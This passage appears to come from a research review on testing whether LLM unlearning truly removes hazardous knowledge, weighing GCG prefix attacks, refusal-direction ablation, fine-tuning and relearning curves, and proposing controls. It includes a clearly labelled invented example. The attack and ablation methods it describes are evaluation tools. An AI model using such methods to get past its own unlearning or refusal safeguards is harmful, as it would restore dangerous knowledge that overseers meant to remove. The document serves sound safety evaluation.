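Feng and colleagues doubt that recovery tests have shown unlearning to be shallow. They argue that the tests can teach the model what they are supposed to uncover, that results depend on the task, and that models can exploit accidental patterns in the questions.

Their main example of teaching is Enhanced GCG, the version of the GCG attack that Łucki and colleagues adapted to unlearned models. It searches for a single 100-token prefix that raises accuracy on all questions. With a vocabulary of about 32,000, each token can carry 15 bits, so the whole prefix can carry 1,500. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits, so the prefix could in principle hold the right answers to 55% of roughly 1,300 questions, which would take about 1,430 bits.

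Łucki and colleagues optimised the prefix on six questions, which contain no information about the answers to more than a thousand others. Those answers would fit in the prefix, but that doesn't show it contains them. Capacity is generally a poor guide to content. Removing one direction of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers involves about two million bits at ordinary precision, but a direction averaged over many questions can't store the answer to each one.

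An experiment by Feng and colleagues supports the objection. They trained a small Llama model on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used seven questions to optimise a prefix on that model. Putting the prefix in front of the questions raised an ordinary Llama's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix injected knowledge, but it might instead have helped the ordinary model use knowledge from pretraining. Either way, the ordinary model had never undergone unlearning, so a gain of 14 points doesn't prove that a test has reversed unlearning.

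The evidence that results depend on the task is stronger. Enhanced GCG raised an unlearned model's accuracy to 53.9% when scored by letter probabilities, but only to 26.3% when the model had to write the answer. Fine-tuning also restored letter accuracy without a similar recovery in accuracy scored by the probability of each option's full text, especially for NPO.

Feng and colleagues then searched for short texts that made Zephyr-7B give the right answer when appended to a question, and counted a success when the text was below a fixed length. They used 100 questions on each WMDP topic and three tasks:

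- When the right letter only had to beat the other three, RMU and NPO lowered the success rate slightly.
- When it had to be the most probable of all tokens, both lowered it a lot.
- When the model had to write out the answer, RMU lowered the success rate but NPO raised it above that of the original model.

NPO looks better on a second measure from the written task than on the first. This measure divides the length of the answer by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, so a higher value means the answer is easier to extract. The median for biology was 2.50 in the original model, 1.58 after NPO and 1.25 after RMU. Both measures favour RMU over NPO, whereas most of Łucki and colleagues' tests favoured NPO.

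Their evidence for accidental patterns is the Phi-1.5 experiment, in which training on some TOFU authors improved the model's answers about others absent from its training data.

One proposal is that a test should inject as little information as possible and reflect how people will use the model. Researchers would state an "injection budget" for each attack and report leakage across several answer formats. The proposal also includes memorisation tests as a strict standard. If a model still reproduces a text from a very short prompt, unlearning has failed, but if it doesn't, unlearning may or may not have worked.

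### Which results survive?

The teaching objection applies to optimised prompts, fine-tuning on the forget set and relearning curves. Feng and colleagues attribute RMU's rise to 62.4% to five samples from the retain set, but according to the table in Łucki and colleagues' paper, the samples came from the forget set, which makes the result more vulnerable to their own objection. Ten retain-set samples worked almost as well, though. The objection doesn't apply to training on arithmetic, and it barely applies to Deeb and Roger's test, which was designed to avoid it.

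Accidental patterns are a bigger problem for that test because it assumes the facts are independent. This assumption is false for TOFU and may be partly false for WMDP. The best way to check for such patterns is to run the test on a model that never learned the facts, as Deeb and Roger did with the invented birthdays.

Task dependence affects every test scored by answer letters, but it weakens claims that unlearning succeeded more than claims that it failed. If a model regains a fact in one format, and controls rule out that it was taught the fact or guessed it, then the fact was in the weights, regardless of the results in other formats. A fact that doesn't return in one format might still have returned in another.

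### Controls for recovery tests

Four controls deal with most of these problems:

- Run the same intervention on the original model. Any gain there comes from practice or better guessing. Łucki and colleagues report no such figure for fine-tuning.
- Run it on a model that never learned the material. Any gain there is new learning.
- Replace the chosen direction with random ones, or the related training text with unrelated text. If accuracy rises just as much, the intervention isn't specific to the topic.
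- Grade written answers to open questions, without telling the grader which model wrote them.

Dorna and colleagues build the comparison with a never-trained model into a formula for retraining on the forget set:

r = (gain of the reference model) / (gain of the unlearned model)

The ratio r is the reference model's gain from retraining divided by the unlearned model's gain, and it is capped at 1. If retraining adds 5 points to the reference model and 20 to the unlearned one, r is 0.25, and most of the unlearned model's gain is unlikely to be new learning. *UNO* (2025) applies the same idea to models that generate images. On a dataset of faces, the forgotten attribute came back more readily in every unlearned model than in a retrained one, though each result came from a single run.

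Lu and colleagues compared IDK training with gradient ascent, NPO and their own method on TOFU by fine-tuning the unlearned models on the forget set. The IDK, gradient ascent and NPO models all regained the forgotten answers quickly. The model unlearned with their own method regained them more slowly, but still fell short of a model retrained without the forget set. They measured ROUGE, so an IDK-trained model's score could rise simply because it stopped refusing.

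*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* has a useful way to summarize a whole relearning curve in one number. It rescales each curve so that 0 is the unlearned model's starting point and 1 is the original model's level, then takes the average height. The paper compares two versions of a method from the same seeds, and the difference has the same sign in all three pairs. Reports should still give the scores before and after retraining next to any such summary, as Xiao and colleagues do in their tables, because a method that removed no knowledge would leave nothing to recover and could look perfectly robust.

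### What each test should show

The table gives the results to expect from a model that merely refuses, one that suppresses the knowledge in some other way, and one that no longer has the knowledge. "Never-trained level" means the score of a model that never learned the material.

| Test | Refusal | Other suppression | Removal | What it can separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| output score | near zero | low | never-trained level | nothing reliably |
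| forced choice | high in the ideal case, often low in practice | low | never-trained level | refusal from removal, if the score is high |
| truth ratio | close to the original model's | shifted, sometimes past the reference model's | like the reference model's | refusal from removal, if refusal training left the ratio alone |
| logit lens | answer often visible before the last layers | often not visible | not visible | refusal from removal, if the answer is visible |
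| removing the refusal direction, with written answers | answers return | little change | no change | refusal from the other two |
| fine-tuning on unrelated data | accuracy returns | accuracy often returns | never-trained level | either kind of suppression from removal, if accuracy returns |
| retraining on held-out facts | accuracy returns | accuracy usually returns | never-trained level | either kind of suppression from removal |
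| relearning curve against a reference model | early jump | usually an early jump | follows the reference model | either kind of suppression from removal |

The first four tests do not modify the model, and none can reliably distinguish removed knowledge from well-hidden suppressed knowledge. Lee, Kim and Jo tested how well such measures distinguish 30 models trained on TOFU's forget set from 30 trained without it. If one model is drawn from each group, the truth ratio ranks them correctly 95% of the time, the logit lens 93% and ROUGE 72%. However, the models in the first group varied in how they were exposed to the facts, not in whether they were trained to suppress them, so these figures may be too optimistic for refusal-trained models.

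The logit lens can miss knowledge even after refusal training. In one DPO model, it gave an erasure score of 0.80 for the answer "historical fiction", while swapping its activations into the original model gave 0.21. DPO had changed how the model represented the answer, so the lens could no longer decode it, but the original model's later layers still could.

### An invented example

Suppose a researcher tests a new unlearning method, M, on 314 independent biology facts the model learned in pretraining. All figures are percentages. "Written answers" are correct replies to open questions, before and after the researcher removes the refusal direction.

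| | Original | M | IDK training | DPO with a refusal | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 61 |
| forced choice | 64 | 33 | 52 | 34 | 34 |
| written answers | 45 → 45 | 6 → 7 | 1 → 42 | 2 → 38 | 5 → 5 |
| forced choice after arithmetic training | 63 | 41 | 60 | 58 | 34 |
| forced choice after retraining on held-out facts | 66 | 52 | 65 | 62 | 36 |

DPO reaches nearly the same forced-choice score as M, so M's score is not evidence that it removed the knowledge, even though removal would produce that score. Ablating the refusal direction restores most of the written answers in both refusal-trained models but almost none in M. M therefore doesn't work by ordinary refusal, though it could still suppress the knowledge in another way.

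Arithmetic training adds 8 points to M and none to the never-trained model. That hints at suppression, but it is barely more than the sampling error. Retraining on held-out facts is more decisive, because M ends up 16 points above the never-trained model, with an error of about 8. The share of the knowledge that the test still finds is

(52 − 36) / (66 − 36) = 53%

The same calculation gives 97% for IDK training and 87% for DPO. M seems to have removed more than refusal training did, but about half of the knowledge is still there, and possibly more, since the test may have missed some.

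If the DPO model had reached only 53% accuracy after retraining, the researcher could no longer credit M with removing more than refusal training does, even though M's own figures would be the same. In the table, the gap between DPO and M is 10 points, with an interval from about 2 to 18 that accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Any remaining budget would therefore be best spent on more training runs.
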